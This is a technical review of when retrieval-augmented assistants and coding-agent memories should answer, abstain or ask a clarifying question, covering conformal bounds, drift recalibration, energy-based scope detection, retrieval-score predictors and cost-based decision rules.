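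Bacellar's thresholds limit how often the relevant passage is missing, so even a valid certificate doesn't limit how often the answer is wrong. The simplest solution is to grade final answers in the calibration set and apply the same bound to those. *TRAQ* (Li, Lee and colleagues, 2023) instead divides the error allowance between retrieval and generation. One conformal threshold on the retrieval scores gives a set of passages that includes the most relevant one with probability at least 1 − α₁. For each passage in the set, the language model writes 30 answers, which the system groups by meaning. A second threshold on the size of the groups keeps a right answer with probability at least 1 − α₂, provided that the model has the relevant passage. The chance that either step fails is at most α₁ + α₂, so with allowances of 5% each, the final set contains a right answer with probability at least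 90%.

The system then returns all the remaining answers instead of abstaining. A user who receives four different answers knows that the system is uncertain, but still has to choose between them. The guarantee also assumes that the relevant passage is among the top 20 and that a right answer is among the 30. For their experiments, Li and colleagues kept only questions that met both conditions, 1,000 per dataset. This excludes the cases where retrieval fails completely, when a warning would be most valuable.

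### When the corpus, retriever or users change

These guarantees all assume that new queries resemble the calibration queries and go through the same system. *Risk-Controlled Lean-as-Judge for Natural-Language Mathematical Reasoning* (2026), which uses a similar bound to decide when to accept solutions to mathematics problems, therefore limits its guarantee to the complete frozen pipeline.

A new retriever can change the scale of the scores, so a threshold of 0.6 admits nearly every query or almost none. Adding documents has subtler effects. Ten near-copies of the parental-leave page would shrink the margin between the top two scores, and a batch of pages on related subjects could raise the top score of queries that the collection still can't answer. The users may also change while the documents and software stay the same. If a staff assistant opens to a second country, questions about that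 country's rules may match the wrong pages with scores as high as usual.

Kotte calibrated the threshold on one dataset and applied it to another, with a target error rate of 10% among answered queries. The error rate exceeded the target in 14 of 16 runs, and in the other two the system abstained on nearly every query. The models were wrong on 40–84% of the new queries, so meeting the target with any threshold would have required abstaining on at least 33–82% of them.

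### Recalibrating from feedback

Adaptive conformal inference adjusts the threshold online, moving it by a small step after each query depending on whether the system has just made an error. When Kotte split the data in their original order to imitate gradual drift, fixed thresholds missed the target in 15 of 25 cases and the adaptive method in 1 of 25. In the transfers between datasets, the adaptive method missed the target in 14 of 16 cases at every step size, like the fixed threshold. However, as Kotte states the update rule, an error lowers the threshold, so the system would answer more queries afterwards, not fewer. This may be a slip in the text, but the favourable result needs to be checked against the code.

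Feedback on answered queries alone isn't enough to handle sudden change. The system can find out whether its answers are right only by risking them, so it learns nothing about them while it abstains. Kotte proves that, for this reason, no method relying only on this feedback can guarantee the target under arbitrary change unless it always abstains. A monitor that also received labels for the abstained queries had no violations in the same 16 transfers, and it still answered 65–97% of queries on datasets where the target was feasible.

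*Online Conformal Abstention Under Adversarial Bandit Feedback* (Lee, Jung and Park, 2025) gives a weaker guarantee but needs only a thumbs-up or thumbs-down on each answer. Its method, ExAUL, keeps a weight for each of 1,000 possible thresholds and uses each rating to update many of them. If an answer with confidence 0.7 turns out to be wrong, every threshold up to 0.7 would have let it through, so all of those lose weight. The excess rate of wrong answers over the target shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√T after T queries. This is slow enough that after 30,000 queries, the bound at 95% confidence still allows about seven wrong answers per 100 queries beyond the target.

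In practice, ExAUL's error rate stayed below its theoretical bound but sometimes exceeded the target. Lee and colleagues ran 60,000 questions through GPT-5.4 with a 10% target, mixing TriviaQA with the harder Natural Questions. The error rate among answers was 7.0% when a fifth of the questions came from the harder dataset and 13.8% when four fifths did. In each mixture, the rate was about 5–7% on TriviaQA and 16–21% on Natural Questions, so some users can get far worse answers even when the overall rate is satisfactory. The feedback was also more reliable than most operators can expect, because it came from a language model that could see the reference answer. An employee who asks about parental leave may give a thumbs-up to a confident wrong answer.

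A full recalibration needs a new random sample of queries from the changed conditions, including those on which the system currently abstains. The operator should first freeze the documents, retriever, prompt and language model, then refit the confidence score on one part of the sample and choose the threshold on another. The binomial bound determines how large the second part must be. If 15% of answers are wrong, certifying a 20% target error rate with SGR at δ = 0.10 takes about 350 answered queries, or 700 labeled queries at 50% coverage. Between recalibrations, the operator can monitor coverage without labels. If coverage jumps from 60% to 75% in the week after an index update, the old threshold no longer selects the same kind of query, but steady coverage doesn't prove the error rate has stayed the same.

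## Questions the collection cannot answer: women's health and nuclear regulation

Some questions, like the one about the gym in the handbook example, have no answer anywhere in the collection, and asking the user to clarify won't help. A wide top-two margin doesn't rule this out, because an irrelevant passage can score far above others that are even less relevant. Suppose someone asks a nuclear regulator's assistant what a certain decree requires, and the decree isn't in the collection. The top-ranked page, which only cites the decree by number in a cross-reference, scores 0.62, and the second scores 0.45. The margin of 0.17 looks decisive, but the top page contains none of the decree's requirements.

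Ambiguous evidence is a different problem from missing evidence, because the collection contains an answer, or several that disagree. *When Evidence Conflicts* (Han, Lan and Kilicoglu, 2026) studies such disagreement in biomedical question answering and calls for abstention methods that take it into account. Two other specialised collections, one on women's health and one on Czech nuclear regulation, show how well a system can detect missing evidence.

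### An energy score for the question

Shankar, Wong and colleagues (2025), in *Energy Landscapes Enable Reliable Abstention in Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models for Healthcare*, trained a small network to decide whether a question falls within a set of guidelines on obstetrics and gynaecology. The network takes only the question as input, not the retrieved passages, and outputs a number called the energy. Training lowers the energy of questions like those the guidelines answer and raises the energy of others. The system answers when the energy is below a threshold and abstains when it is above. Energy isn't a probability and has no fixed scale, so the operator has to use labelled questions to set the threshold.

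ChatGPT-4o generated 2.6 million questions from guidelines that clinicians had selected, and the clinicians checked a subset of the questions. The researchers used clustering to pick 100,000 representative questions, called anchors, for training and testing. They paired each anchor with a positive, a very similar question from the guidelines, and with several negatives, which the network should learn to tell apart from the anchor. The negatives always included a "hard" one, which a language model wrote by keeping the anchor's structure but changing the specialty, for example by replacing the uterus with the prostate.

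For each negative, the loss has two main terms:

similarity term = softplus(m_sim + cos(anchor, negative) − cos(anchor, positive))

energy term = λ × softplus(E_positive − E_negative + m_E)

In its simplest form, softplus(x) is ln(1 + eˣ), which is close to zero when x is well below zero and close to x when x is large. The constant λ sets the weight of the energy term. With λ = 1 and m_E = 1, a positive with energy −2 and a negative with energy 2 give a penalty of ln(1 + e⁻³), or 0.05. If their energies are 0.5 and 0.7, the positive still has the lower energy, but the penalty is 1.17, so training keeps pushing them apart.

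Machine-learning researchers use the word "margin" for constants such as m_sim and m_E, which they choose before training to set how far apart positives and negatives should be. These constants are unrelated to the top-two margin, which the system measures for each query.

Oddly, the pool of negatives used in training includes other questions from the guidelines, so the energy term as written also raises the energy of questions the system should answer.

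### Easy and hard questions

The easy test split mixes in-scope questions with questions from two public datasets, MedMCQA, which covers many medical subjects, and SQuAD, which has general questions about Wikipedia articles. The hard split uses the rewritten questions about other specialties. Shankar and colleagues compared the energy model with two baselines, a softmax classifier and a nearest-neighbour score. The classifier uses the same kind of network but outputs probabilities for "in scope" and "out of scope". They call it calibrated, though the only calibration they describe is choosing its threshold on validation data. The nearest-neighbour score is based on the cosine similarity between the new question and the five closest stored ones. It needs no training and is the most similar of the three to a retriever's top score.

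On the easy split, the nearest-neighbour score did best, with an AUROC of 0.998, and the two trained models scored above 0.98 when their training included both easy and hard negatives. On the hard split, the nearest-neighbour score fell to 0.855, compared with about 0.95 for softmax and 0.961 for the energy model. Similarity alone is enough to reject a question about economics, but it is less reliable for a question about the prostate, which can look much like one about the uterus.

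The nearest-neighbour threshold also transferred badly. On the hard split, its detection error was above 0.42, where guessing gives 0.5. Detection error is the average of the false positive and false negative rates. An AUROC of 0.855 means that some threshold has an error of at most 0.27, so the threshold chosen on validation data didn't suit these questions.

The energy model is only slightly better than softmax in AUROC, but the difference matters more at a strict operating point. With a threshold that accepts 95% of in-scope questions, softmax also accepts 33.1% of the hard out-of-scope ones. The energy model accepts 23.5%, which is still a lot for a medical assistant.

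These results depend heavily on the negatives used in training. Without hard negatives, the AUROC on the hard split fell to about 0.58. With only hard negatives, the models accepted about 97% of the easy out-of-scope questions at the 95% setting. A model that has learned to distinguish gynaecology from urology may therefore fail to reject a question about football. The abstract's claim that specific types of negatives are not essential for generalising to hard cases is hard to reconcile with these figures.

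The hard test questions also come from the same rewriting procedure as the hard training questions, so 0.961 probably overstates performance on real questions near the edge of the collection. Shankar and colleagues list dangerous cases that don't involve swapping one organ for another, such as a question about a child when the guidelines cover adults, or about a hospital's own policy. A score based only on the question also can't show whether the retriever found the right guideline. The researchers haven't connected the model to a complete RAG system or tested it with clinicians.

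### What the margin-structured version adds

The workshop paper *The Energy to Say No* presents a Margin-Structured Energy-Based Model for the same task. The margins in the model's name are presumably training constants like m_sim and m_E. The new experiment uses identical negatives for training and validation, and adds two standard baselines for detecting unfamiliar inputs, ODIN and Mahalanobis distance. The table gives the AUROC on three splits, the last of which mixes easy and hard questions.

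| Model | Hard | Easy | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Margin-structured energy model | 0.946 | 0.977 | 0.961 |
| Softmax | 0.895 | 0.937 | 0.916 |

The energy model's lead on the hard split grows from about 0.01 to 0.05, mainly because softmax does worse than before. At the 95% setting, the energy model accepts 41.3% of hard out-of-scope questions and softmax accepts 69.4%. The energy model still beats softmax, but the size of its lead seems to depend on how the researchers set up the training. This paper calls a mix of hard and easy negatives essential.

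### Five decrees and 1,510 synthetic queries

Veselý's thesis, *Methods for Calibration and Uncertainty Quantification* (2026), uses the retrieval scores instead. It is about an assistant for the State Office for Nuclear Safety, the Czech nuclear regulator. Some of the regulator's material is classified, so the assistant can't send it to an outside company's model, and any confidence check has to run on modest local hardware.

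The test collection has 517 page images from five decrees. GPT-4o wrote 1,510 queries for it, of which 510 are standard questions that a single page answers and 500 are paraphrases of these, some of them across Czech and English. The other 500 are what Veselý calls adversarial queries, meaning that the collection contains no relevant page, not even a partly relevant one. They don't involve an attack on the system. There are 125 queries of each of these types:

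- questions that cite a Czech decree missing from the collection
- questions about a topic in the same field that the collection doesn't cover, such as international conventions
- requests to compare or combine two concepts that appear in the collection but that it doesn't connect
- questions about a procedure or institution that the collection doesn't describe

The requests to combine two concepts don't fit the definition well, because the collection has material on each concept. They could well be the hardest to detect, but Veselý doesn't report results by type.

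### What a missing answer does to the scores

Veselý's predictor, GeneralQPP, uses 24 features. Fifteen describe the shape of the score list, four describe similarity scores across the whole collection, and five describe the question's wording, such as its length and whether it contains digits. A linear model fitted on 1,208 queries combines them to predict whether retrieval will put a page with the full answer in the top 10. The other 302 queries are for testing.

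Three of Veselý's example queries show how the shape helps. The last column is the mean of the three highest scores minus the mean of the scores ranked 11 to 30.

| Query | Outcome | s1 − s10 | Top three minus places 11–30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Page found | 0.321 | 0.210 |
| Paraphrase | Page found | 0.019 | 0.048 |
| Adversarial | No page exists | 0.013 | 0.022 |

For the paraphrase, several pages on the subject have similar scores, so s1 − s10 is almost as small as for the adversarial query. Comparing them with lower-ranked pages still shows a group of better matches at the top. Veselý picked these examples as illustrations. The predictor combines many features because the difference between the last two examples is small.

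The top score alone can't detect adversarial queries. It averages 0.417 for them and 0.410 for answerable ones, and its AUROC is 0.489, slightly worse than guessing. Veselý attributes GeneralQPP's success to score lists that are both flat and low, but these averages support only the claim that the lists are flat.

One feature, (s1 − s2) / (s1 − s10), uses the top-two margin directly. When Veselý searched for a smaller set of features that would work on unfamiliar subjects, the search kept s1 − s10 and dropped this ratio. As in Bacellar's test, the features overlap, so its removal is only weak evidence against the margin.

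### Adding a model that reads the pages

Veselý also used Qwen3.5-35B, an open-weight language model that accepts images, to rate from 0 to 100 how sufficient the ten retrieved pages were. A hybrid predictor uses this rating as a 25th feature. In the table, the first two columns of figures are AUROCs, and the third is the share of adversarial queries accepted at a threshold that accepts 90% of standard queries.

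| Method | Retrieval success | Adversarial detection | Adversarial accepted | Time per query |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top score | 0.545 | 0.489 | – | 0.007 ms |
| GeneralQPP | 0.905 | 0.949 | 12% | 2 ms |
| LLM judge | 0.876 | 0.886 | 28% | 6.3 s |
| GeneralQPP and judge | 0.931 | 0.970 | 6% | 6.3 s |

The judge does worse than the score features even though it reads the pages. Veselý explains that a question about reactor safety may bring up pages on radiation protection, and the judge has trouble telling related text from text that answers the question. *Your Retriever Already Knows*, a paper on the same experiments, reports that GeneralQPP and the judge each accept about 12% of adversarial queries with the threshold at 0.5. But at that threshold the judge also accepts fewer answerable queries, and when its threshold is lowered to accept 90% of the standard ones, it accepts 28% of the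 adversarial ones.

The hybrid's AUROC of 0.931 mostly reflects how well it detects adversarial queries, which make up 100 of the 128 failures in the test set. Its AUROC among answerable queries is only 0.759, so it is much better at detecting that the collection has no answer than that the search missed one. The 6% acceptance rate is a rough estimate, since six acceptances in 100 queries are compatible with a true rate of 2% to 13%.

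GeneralQPP isn't essential to the hybrid's result on this collection. Combining the judge with 18 predictors from earlier research gives 0.932 for retrieval success and 0.960 for adversarial detection. With only the top five pages, which is closer to what many systems put in the prompt, the hybrid with GeneralQPP reaches 0.911 and 0.954.

The judge takes about 3,000 times as long as GeneralQPP, so an operator might want to use it only for doubtful cases. Veselý proposes answering when GeneralQPP's confidence is high, calling the judge when it is intermediate, and abstaining or referring the question to a person when it is low. If a fifth of queries went to the judge, the average check would take about 1.3 seconds instead of 6.3. But the experiment ran the judge on every query, so it doesn't show how much accuracy the system would lose by using the judge less often.

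On other collections, the judge may not be worth the time. Veselý ran the same comparison on ViDoRe, a benchmark with 14,514 queries in eight fields, where some queries have only partly relevant pages. GeneralQPP had an AUROC of 0.856, the judge 0.649 and the hybrid 0.863. The hybrid's gain over GeneralQPP could easily be chance. When the search failed, the judge still rated the pages 77 out of 100 on average.

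### What synthetic questions leave unproved

The regulator had no logs of real user queries during development, so all 1,510 queries are synthetic. GPT-4o wrote each standard question from the text of one page and was told that the page must answer it. Real users, who haven't seen the page, leave out details, use the wrong terms and ask about several things at once. This could narrow the gaps between retrieval scores even when the collection contains the answer.

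GeneralQPP may also have learned to recognise how GPT-4o phrases adversarial questions. A question that cites a missing decree probably contains a number, and the adversarial example above has an average word length of 7.4 characters, compared with 5.1 and 6.0 for the two answerable ones. Veselý didn't test GeneralQPP on the regulator's documents without the five wording features. Recognising the phrasing probably had a limited effect, because six older statistics that use little beyond the scores reached 0.908 on adversarial detection. It could still account for some of GeneralQPP's lead over them.

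A new collection would need its own labelled queries. When Veselý trained GeneralQPP on seven ViDoRe fields and tested it on the eighth, the average AUROC fell from 0.856 to 0.706. The smaller feature set reached 0.719, but Veselý chose its features using the same eight fields, so that figure is somewhat too high. All the results come from one retriever.

Neither the thesis nor the women's health study graded final answers, and neither tested questions with two valid readings.

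## Match, ambiguous or abstain: a coding agent's memory

A coding agent is a language model that edits files, runs commands and checks the results. Some agents keep a memory of problems they have solved, so they can look up the earlier fix when an error recurs. *Feedback-Normalized Developer Memory for Reinforcement-Learning Coding Agents* (Iscan, 2026) describes such a memory. For each new error, an explicit rule uses the top-two margin to choose one of three decisions: match, ambiguous or abstain.

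### One fix among similar errors

The margin suits this task better than most of the earlier ones. It did badly on reranking datasets where several passages were relevant, but an error usually needs one particular fix. If two different fixes score almost the same, at least one is probably wrong, so a small margin is a useful warning.

Choosing the wrong fix can also do more damage than a wrong answer in a chat. Iscan (2026), in *Learning When to Remember*, describes, for example, a Python project where a locked database and an outdated database structure produced almost identical logs, but the first required closing a leftover connection and the second running an update command. In such cases the agent confidently applied the stored fix and made things worse. The wrong fix stays in the prompt, where it can influence every later step.

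The newer memory is mainly for reinforcement-learning (RL) code, which trains a program by trial and reward. Mistakes in such code often cause no error message. Many of these programs learn from a target value:

y = r + γ × (1 − d) × max Q

Here r is the reward just received, max Q is the estimated value of the best next action, γ is the weight on future rewards, and d is 1 if the episode has ended and 0 otherwise. If the factor (1 − d) is missing, the program counts future rewards even after the episode has ended. Computing Q with the wrong network is a different mistake in the same line. Both mistakes may show up only as poor learning, but they need different fixes.

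The margin can still be misleading if the memory holds the same fix twice, as it was with the near-duplicate pages in the handbook example. Developers can reduce this problem by confirming that two records should be merged.

### The decision rule

The system retrieves candidate fixes and computes features for each, with values between −1 and 1. Some features compare the wording, exception, command, file path and project with those of the current error. Others describe the fix's history. The recency feature, for example, is 1 / (1 + age in days / 30), so a fix that is 30 days old gets half the value of a new one. The score is a weighted sum of the features, limited to between 0 and 0.999.

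The upper limit can reduce the margin to zero even when one fix has a clearly higher weighted sum. For example, sums of 1.30 and 1.05 both get a score of 0.999. How often this happens depends on the weights, which Iscan doesn't report.

The rule has three thresholds: an accept threshold τa, a lower "weak" threshold τw, and an ambiguity margin τm, which is the smallest top-two margin that counts as a clear lead. It also has a compatibility check, which tests whether the leading fix suits the current path, command, project and type of problem. The decisions are:

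- match if s1 ≥ τa, s1 − s2 ≥ τm and the leading fix passes the check
- ambiguous if s1 ≥ τw and s1 − s2 < τm
- abstain if there are no candidates, s1 < τw or the leading fix fails the check

The agent receives the leading candidates if the decision is match or ambiguous, and nothing if it is abstain. Iscan gives no values for the three thresholds and doesn't explain how they were set. The table shows the rule applied to four invented score pairs, with invented thresholds of τa = 0.70, τw = 0.40 and τm = 0.10.

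| s1 | s2 | Margin | Decision if the check passes | Decision if the check fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.86 | 0.60 | 0.26 | Match | Abstain |
| 0.86 | 0.82 | 0.04 | Ambiguous | Ambiguous and abstain |
| 0.55 | 0.25 | 0.30 | None | Abstain |
| 0.30 | 0.12 | 0.18 | Abstain | Abstain |

### Where the rule breaks down

The third pair shows the first defect. When the check passes, its top score of 0.55 is too low for a match and too high for abstention, and its margin of 0.30 is too large for an ambiguous result. The rule as printed gives no decision, so the outcome depends on the software's default behavior.

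The second pair has the opposite defect, because it meets the conditions for both ambiguous and abstain if the leading fix fails the check. Software that tests the conditions in the printed order would return ambiguous and show the agent the failed fix. In the first pair, the same failure would hide the fix, so an incompatible fix would reach the agent only if another fix had a similar score.

Both defects disappear if the software first tests for abstention, then for a match, and calls everything else ambiguous. The pair 0.55 and 0.25 would then count as ambiguous because the top score is weak, even though the two scores are not close. An operator who worries more about wrong fixes than missed ones could have the software abstain in such cases instead.

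Another weakness is that the system checks only the leading fix, so if the fix at 0.86 is incompatible and the one at 0.82 is right, it may abstain without considering the second. The retrieval method in *DreamBench-SWE* (2026), a benchmark for software agents' memories, first removes memories that are outdated, too risky or outside the current project, and then ranks the rest. A margin computed after filtering would compare the top memory only with other compatible ones. The benchmark doesn't show whether the filter helps, because the planned comparison with ranking by similarity alone was not run and the rate of harmful memories was zero in every condition.

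### A lone candidate always looks decisive

When there is only one candidate, Iscan sets s2 to zero, so the margin equals the candidate's own score. A lone fix with a score of 0.78 has a margin of 0.78. If the accept threshold is at least as high as the ambiguity margin, any lone candidate that meets the threshold also meets the margin, so the margin adds no protection.

Suppose the memory contains the fix for the locked database but not the one for the out-of-date structure. When the structure is out of date, the search may return only the locked-database fix, with a high score because the logs are so similar. The compatibility check is then the only safeguard. This is most likely when the memory is new and holds few fixes, which is also when the agent has the least feedback on which of them work. A lone candidate that scores 0.55 would have a margin of 0.55 and fall into the gap between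 match and abstain.

### What a wrong fix costs

Operators who want to set the thresholds themselves could start from the cost of each mistake, as in Chow's rule. *Learning When to Remember* assigns a reward of 2.0 to a fix that the agent reuses successfully, −4.0 to a false match and 0.5 to a correct abstention. If p is the chance that the leading fix is right, and we ignore other outcomes and small costs for time and text length, using it is worthwhile when

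2p − 4(1 − p) ≥ 0.5(1 − p)

which gives p ≥ 0.69. The newer paper uses 1 for a verified fix and −1 for a false match, which lowers the break-even point to 0.5 if abstaining is worth zero. Neither paper derives its decision thresholds from these numbers. To do so, an operator would need a calibration set of labelled errors.

### The 200-case test

Iscan tested the newer memory on 200 fixed cases, each with an expected decision. Of these, 160 were about RL code and 40 about other software problems. In 80 of the cases, called hard negatives, a stored fix resembles the right one but shouldn't be used.

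The system made the expected decision in 80.0% of cases and produced no false matches on the hard negatives. In the other 40 cases, it abstained when the expected decision was a match. These were the only cases that didn't involve RL, with ten each on database paths on Windows drives, non-standard feedback labels, missing project information, and mismatched commands and paths. The system scored 100% on the RL cases and 0% on the rest, so its overall score depends on the mix of cases.

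A small margin probably didn't cause these failures, because the rule treats a small margin as ambiguous rather than abstaining. Iscan suggests that the compatibility checks can be too strict. That fits the types of failure, several of which involve the paths, commands and project information that the checks compare.

Wrong abstentions can also be hard to notice in use. The system is designed to link a developer's later fix to the earlier search, which could show that the search should have returned a stored fix. But it recorded no feedback for any of the 40 wrong abstentions in the test.

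The revised software made no false matches on the 80 hard negatives, which is encouraging but weak evidence about how it would do on new cases. If the 80 had been a fresh random sample, zero false matches would put the true rate below 3.7% at 95% confidence. But an earlier version suppressed 97.5% of the same cases, letting two through, and the revision may have been fitted to them, so a fair test would need new ones.

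### No test of the margin itself

The test can't show how much the margin contributed. Iscan compared the system with and without a learned ranking component, but both versions used the margin. Their accuracy was identical, as expected, because the component only recorded what it would have done and didn't affect decisions. Iscan lists five simpler versions for future tests, including plain retrieval, but none removes only the margin. The results also omit how many cases ended as ambiguous, so the margin may not have changed any decisions.

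The earlier paper does include plain retrieval, although with different software and a smaller test. On 32 hard negatives, plain retrieval put a stored fix into the prompt every time, and 75.0% of the cases counted as false matches. Adding a simple abstention rule reduced false matches to zero. Iscan's more complex controller, which uses the top-two margin as one of 16 features, also produced no false matches.

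But the controller achieved this by being extremely cautious. In a separate test of 56 cases, it abstained on all of them, and 24 of those abstentions were wrong. It was more useful in a replay of 40 recorded events, run twice with different random seeds. Counting justified abstentions as successes, it succeeded in 62.5% of cases with no false matches, while plain retrieval succeeded in 50.0% and had a false-match rate of 17.5%. When the controller had to use a stored fix every time, its false-match rate rose to the same 17.5%. This supports having an abstention option but is little evidence about the margin.

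### From a stored fix to working code

In both of Iscan's papers, the outcomes come from labels attached to the test cases. No agent used the stored fixes to repair code, so the results don't show whether the memory leads to better software. Other benchmarks from 2026 have tested whether different memories do.

*VibeMemBench* (2026) contains 111 coding tasks, each with at least one past experience that had helped a reference model. Giving that experience to five other models raised the success rate of four of them by 1.1 to 4.5 percentage points, but the confidence intervals all included zero. In a second test, four existing memory systems each supplied their top-ranked experience to three of the models. In 11 of the 12 combinations, the agent did no better than without memory. The main problem was that the stored records contained too much of the original transcript, so a better rule for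 choosing between records would solve only part of the problem.

A related fix can also be harmful. *MemDev-Bench* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examined tasks that an agent had solved in all three runs without memory. It found 115 failures with memory in which a stored solution had visibly influenced the mistake. The agents tended to follow the solution without checking whether it fitted the current task. Most often, they applied it to the wrong component or stage, sometimes after finding the right file. When the history contained only related tasks, solutions with incompatible assumptions caused the most failures. A large margin offers little protection because the misleading solution may be the closest match by far. The compatibility check in Iscan's rule addresses this problem, provided that it can detect the mismatch.

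A margin rule could be tested on a task like the one in *REM* (Chen, Herrero-Vidal and colleagues, 2026). For each of 99 bug-fixing tasks, the system selects one of 300 past runs and never abstains. The best version chose the run labelled as related in 68.7% of tasks. In the other 31, a small margin might have indicated a poor match. It is uncertain whether abstaining on those tasks would help, because when the researchers deliberately supplied an unrelated summary, the agent made almost no use of it and solved 23 tasks, the same number as without memory.

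The two strongest of the five models solved fewer tasks with memory than without it, even when they received the record of the correct past run. Claude Opus 4.8, for example, fell from 47.5% to 39.4% with memory. Each model had only one run, so the size of the loss is uncertain. If the pattern holds, an operator should first check whether an agent benefits from memory, because a rule that selects the right fix would not prevent this loss.

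## Asking the user when the query has several readings

A user who asks when the Cambridge office closes knows which Cambridge they mean. The system can't determine this from retrieval scores or another search, but the user can say it in one word. However, a question interrupts the user, and it achieves nothing if the query had only one reading or the reply doesn't help. The system therefore has to detect queries with several readings and then decide whether to ask.

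### Coherence among the retrieved passages

Arabzadeh, Seifikar and Clarke (2022), in *Unsupervised Question Clarity Prediction Through Retrieved Item Coherency*, use the retrieved passages to detect ambiguous queries. For example, "Tell me about defender" could refer to a Land Rover, a 1981 arcade game or Microsoft Defender, so a search for it is likely to return passages on unrelated subjects. A search for folk remedies for a sore throat, by contrast, could return passages that all come from one article.

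Their method has three steps:

1. Retrieve the top 20 passages with BM25.
2. For each of the 380 ordered pairs of passages, have a small pretrained language model predict whether the second passage could follow the first in a text. If it could, link them.
3. Measure how well connected the resulting network is.

One measure, node connectivity, is the smallest number of passages whose removal would split the network. Average node connectivity counts the routes that connect each pair of passages without sharing an intermediate passage, then averages the counts over all pairs.

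Suppose a search returns five passages about the car and five about the software, with every possible link inside each group and none between the groups. The network's node connectivity is 0 because it is already split. Two passages in the same group have four separate routes between them, one direct and three through another passage. Of the 45 pairs, 20 are in the same group and the rest have no route, so the average number of separate routes per pair is 20 × 4 / 45, or about 1.8. If all ten passages were about one subject and fully linked, the average would be 9.

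The main test used ClariQ, a set of almost 300 web-search topics that annotators rated from 1 (clear) to 4 (most in need of clarification). Arabzadeh and colleagues counted topics rated 3 or 4 as needing a clarifying question. The table gives the AUROC for predicting which topics need one.

| Method | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Average node connectivity, links from MiniLM | 0.792 |
| Node connectivity, links from BERT | 0.767 |
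| BART, fine-tuned on ClariQ's labels | 0.739 |
| NQC | 0.690 |
| WIG, another score-based predictor | 0.552 |

NQC, which measures score spread, does better than chance but worse than the best coherence measures. The researchers didn't test the top-two margin.

Arabzadeh and colleagues then applied the methods to AmbigNQ, a set of factual questions for which annotators listed the possible readings and their answers. The share of questions that their own method flagged rose steadily with the number of listed readings. NQC showed the same pattern, but the BART model didn't, probably because it had learned features specific to ClariQ.

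### Why a small margin is not enough

The top-two margin compares each passage with the query, whereas coherence compares the passages with each other. If two passages have cosine similarities a and b to the query, their similarity to each other can lie anywhere between

ab − √((1 − a²)(1 − b²)) and ab + √((1 − a²)(1 − b²))

For the handbook scores of 0.82 and 0.81, this range runs from 0.33 to almost 1. The same margin of 0.01 can therefore come from two copies of the parental-leave page or from two pages on different subjects. An ambiguous query can also have a large margin, for instance if the collection has a full page on Microsoft Defender and only a brief mention of the car.

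Retrieved passages that are unrelated to each other suggest that the query has several readings, but they don't prove it. The gym query returned unrelated passages because the handbook doesn't answer it. Passages for different readings can also seem related. The closing times of two Cambridge offices read like consecutive lines of one list, so a language model might well link them and miss the ambiguity.

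### When a question pays for itself

Chow's rule compares the expected cost of answering, (1 − p) × W, with the cost of abstaining, A. Asking adds a third option. If a question costs Q and the user's reply changes the chance of a right answer from p to p′, then

expected cost of asking = Q + the smaller of (1 − p′) × W and A

The formula includes A because the system can still abstain after the user replies. Asking is worthwhile when its expected loss is lower than that of the other two options.

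Suppose the system loses 10 points for a wrong answer, 3 for abstaining and 1 for asking a question. For the Cambridge query, p is 0.55 because the user is slightly more likely to mean one office than the other, and the user's reply raises it to 0.9. The expected loss is then 4.5 points for answering immediately and 3 for abstaining. For asking, it is 2, which is 1 for the question plus 1 for the remaining 10% chance of a wrong answer, so the system should ask. Asking remains the best choice as long as the reply raises p above 0.8.

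Asking carries a penalty even if the reply is perfect, so with the values assumed here, it is never worthwhile when p is already 0.9 or higher. It also isn't worthwhile when the reply leaves p unchanged, as with the handbook's conflicting mileage rates. The system therefore has to estimate how much a reply would help, because a low p alone doesn't justify asking.

Some replies help more than others, and averaging over them understates the value of asking. Suppose 80% of replies make the answer certain and 20% leave it with a 0.5 chance of being correct. The average chance is 0.9, which gives an expected loss of 1 if the penalty for a wrong answer is 10. But the system can abstain after the unhelpful replies, at a penalty of 3, which lowers the expected loss to 0.2 × 3 = 0.6.

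Some users leave without replying. If a share u of users do this, and losing a user carries the same penalty as abstaining, the expected penalty for asking is 1 + (1 − u) × 1 + u × 3, or 2 + 2u. Asking is then better than abstaining if fewer than half the users leave. If losing a user is as bad as a wrong answer, the expected penalty is 2 + 9u, and asking is better only if fewer than about 11% leave.

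### Irrelevant questions and impatient users

Wang and Ai (2021), in *Controlling the Risk of Conversational Search via Reinforcement Learning*, trained a search agent to weigh the risk of answering against the risk of asking. One reranker selects the best answer and another selects the best clarifying question. A small neural network then chooses which of the two to give the user, based on the conversation, the candidates and their scores.

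The experiment used 3,762 support conversations from a Microsoft forum. If the agent picks a question that the support staff asked, a simulated user gives the real reply. Any other question counts as irrelevant, and a user with zero tolerance leaves after the first irrelevant question.

An answer earns the reciprocal rank of the right answer in the agent's list. An irrelevant question earns −0.79. A relevant one earns 0.21 plus 0.79 times the best reward the network expects on the next turn. Suppose the right answer is in second place, so that answering now earns 0.5, and a relevant question would move it to first place. Asking then earns 0.21 + 0.79 = 1 if the question is relevant. If q is the chance of that, asking is better when

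q − 0.79 × (1 − q) > 0.5

which gives q > 0.72. The agent should therefore answer if it doubts its own question, even when the query needs clarification.

With users who tolerated no irrelevant questions, the agent gave the right answer in 77.8% of conversations, compared with 74.8% for always answering at once, 75.3% for always asking one question first, and 74.0% for a classifier that predicted only whether the query needed a question. With users who tolerated two irrelevant questions, the agent did no better than always asking one question, at 82.0%.

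The follow-up, *Simulating and Modeling the Risk of Conversational Search* (Wang and Ai, 2021), added two datasets and a limit on how many questions a user will answer, however good the questions are. The table gives the share of Microsoft conversations that ended with the right answer without that limit.

| Strategy | Leaves at first irrelevant question | Tolerates one | Tolerates two |
|---|---|---|---|
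| Answer at once | 39.9% | 39.9% | 39.9% |
| Ask one question, then answer | 37.9% | 43.7% | 46.0% |
| Ask two questions, then answer | 7.2% | 8.9% | 10.3% |
| Agent, text only | 39.2% | 43.8% | 46.1% |
| Agent, scores only | 44.2% | 45.2% | 44.8% |
| Agent, text and scores | 44.6% | 46.5% | 47.9% |
| Perfect decisions | 50.3% | 54.7% | 55.9% |

For the least tolerant users, an agent that uses only the scores performs almost as well as the full agent. These scores cover both the candidate questions and the best answer, so the agent can detect when it has no good question to ask. The result supports using reranker scores to decide when to ask, but it doesn't test the margin between the top two scores.

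When users would answer at most two questions and tolerated no irrelevant ones, the agent's advantage over answering immediately shrank to one percentage point (47.6% against 46.6%). The 46.6% is puzzling because a limit on questions should not affect a strategy that never asks any, so its result should have stayed at 39.9%. The two runs must differ in some other way.

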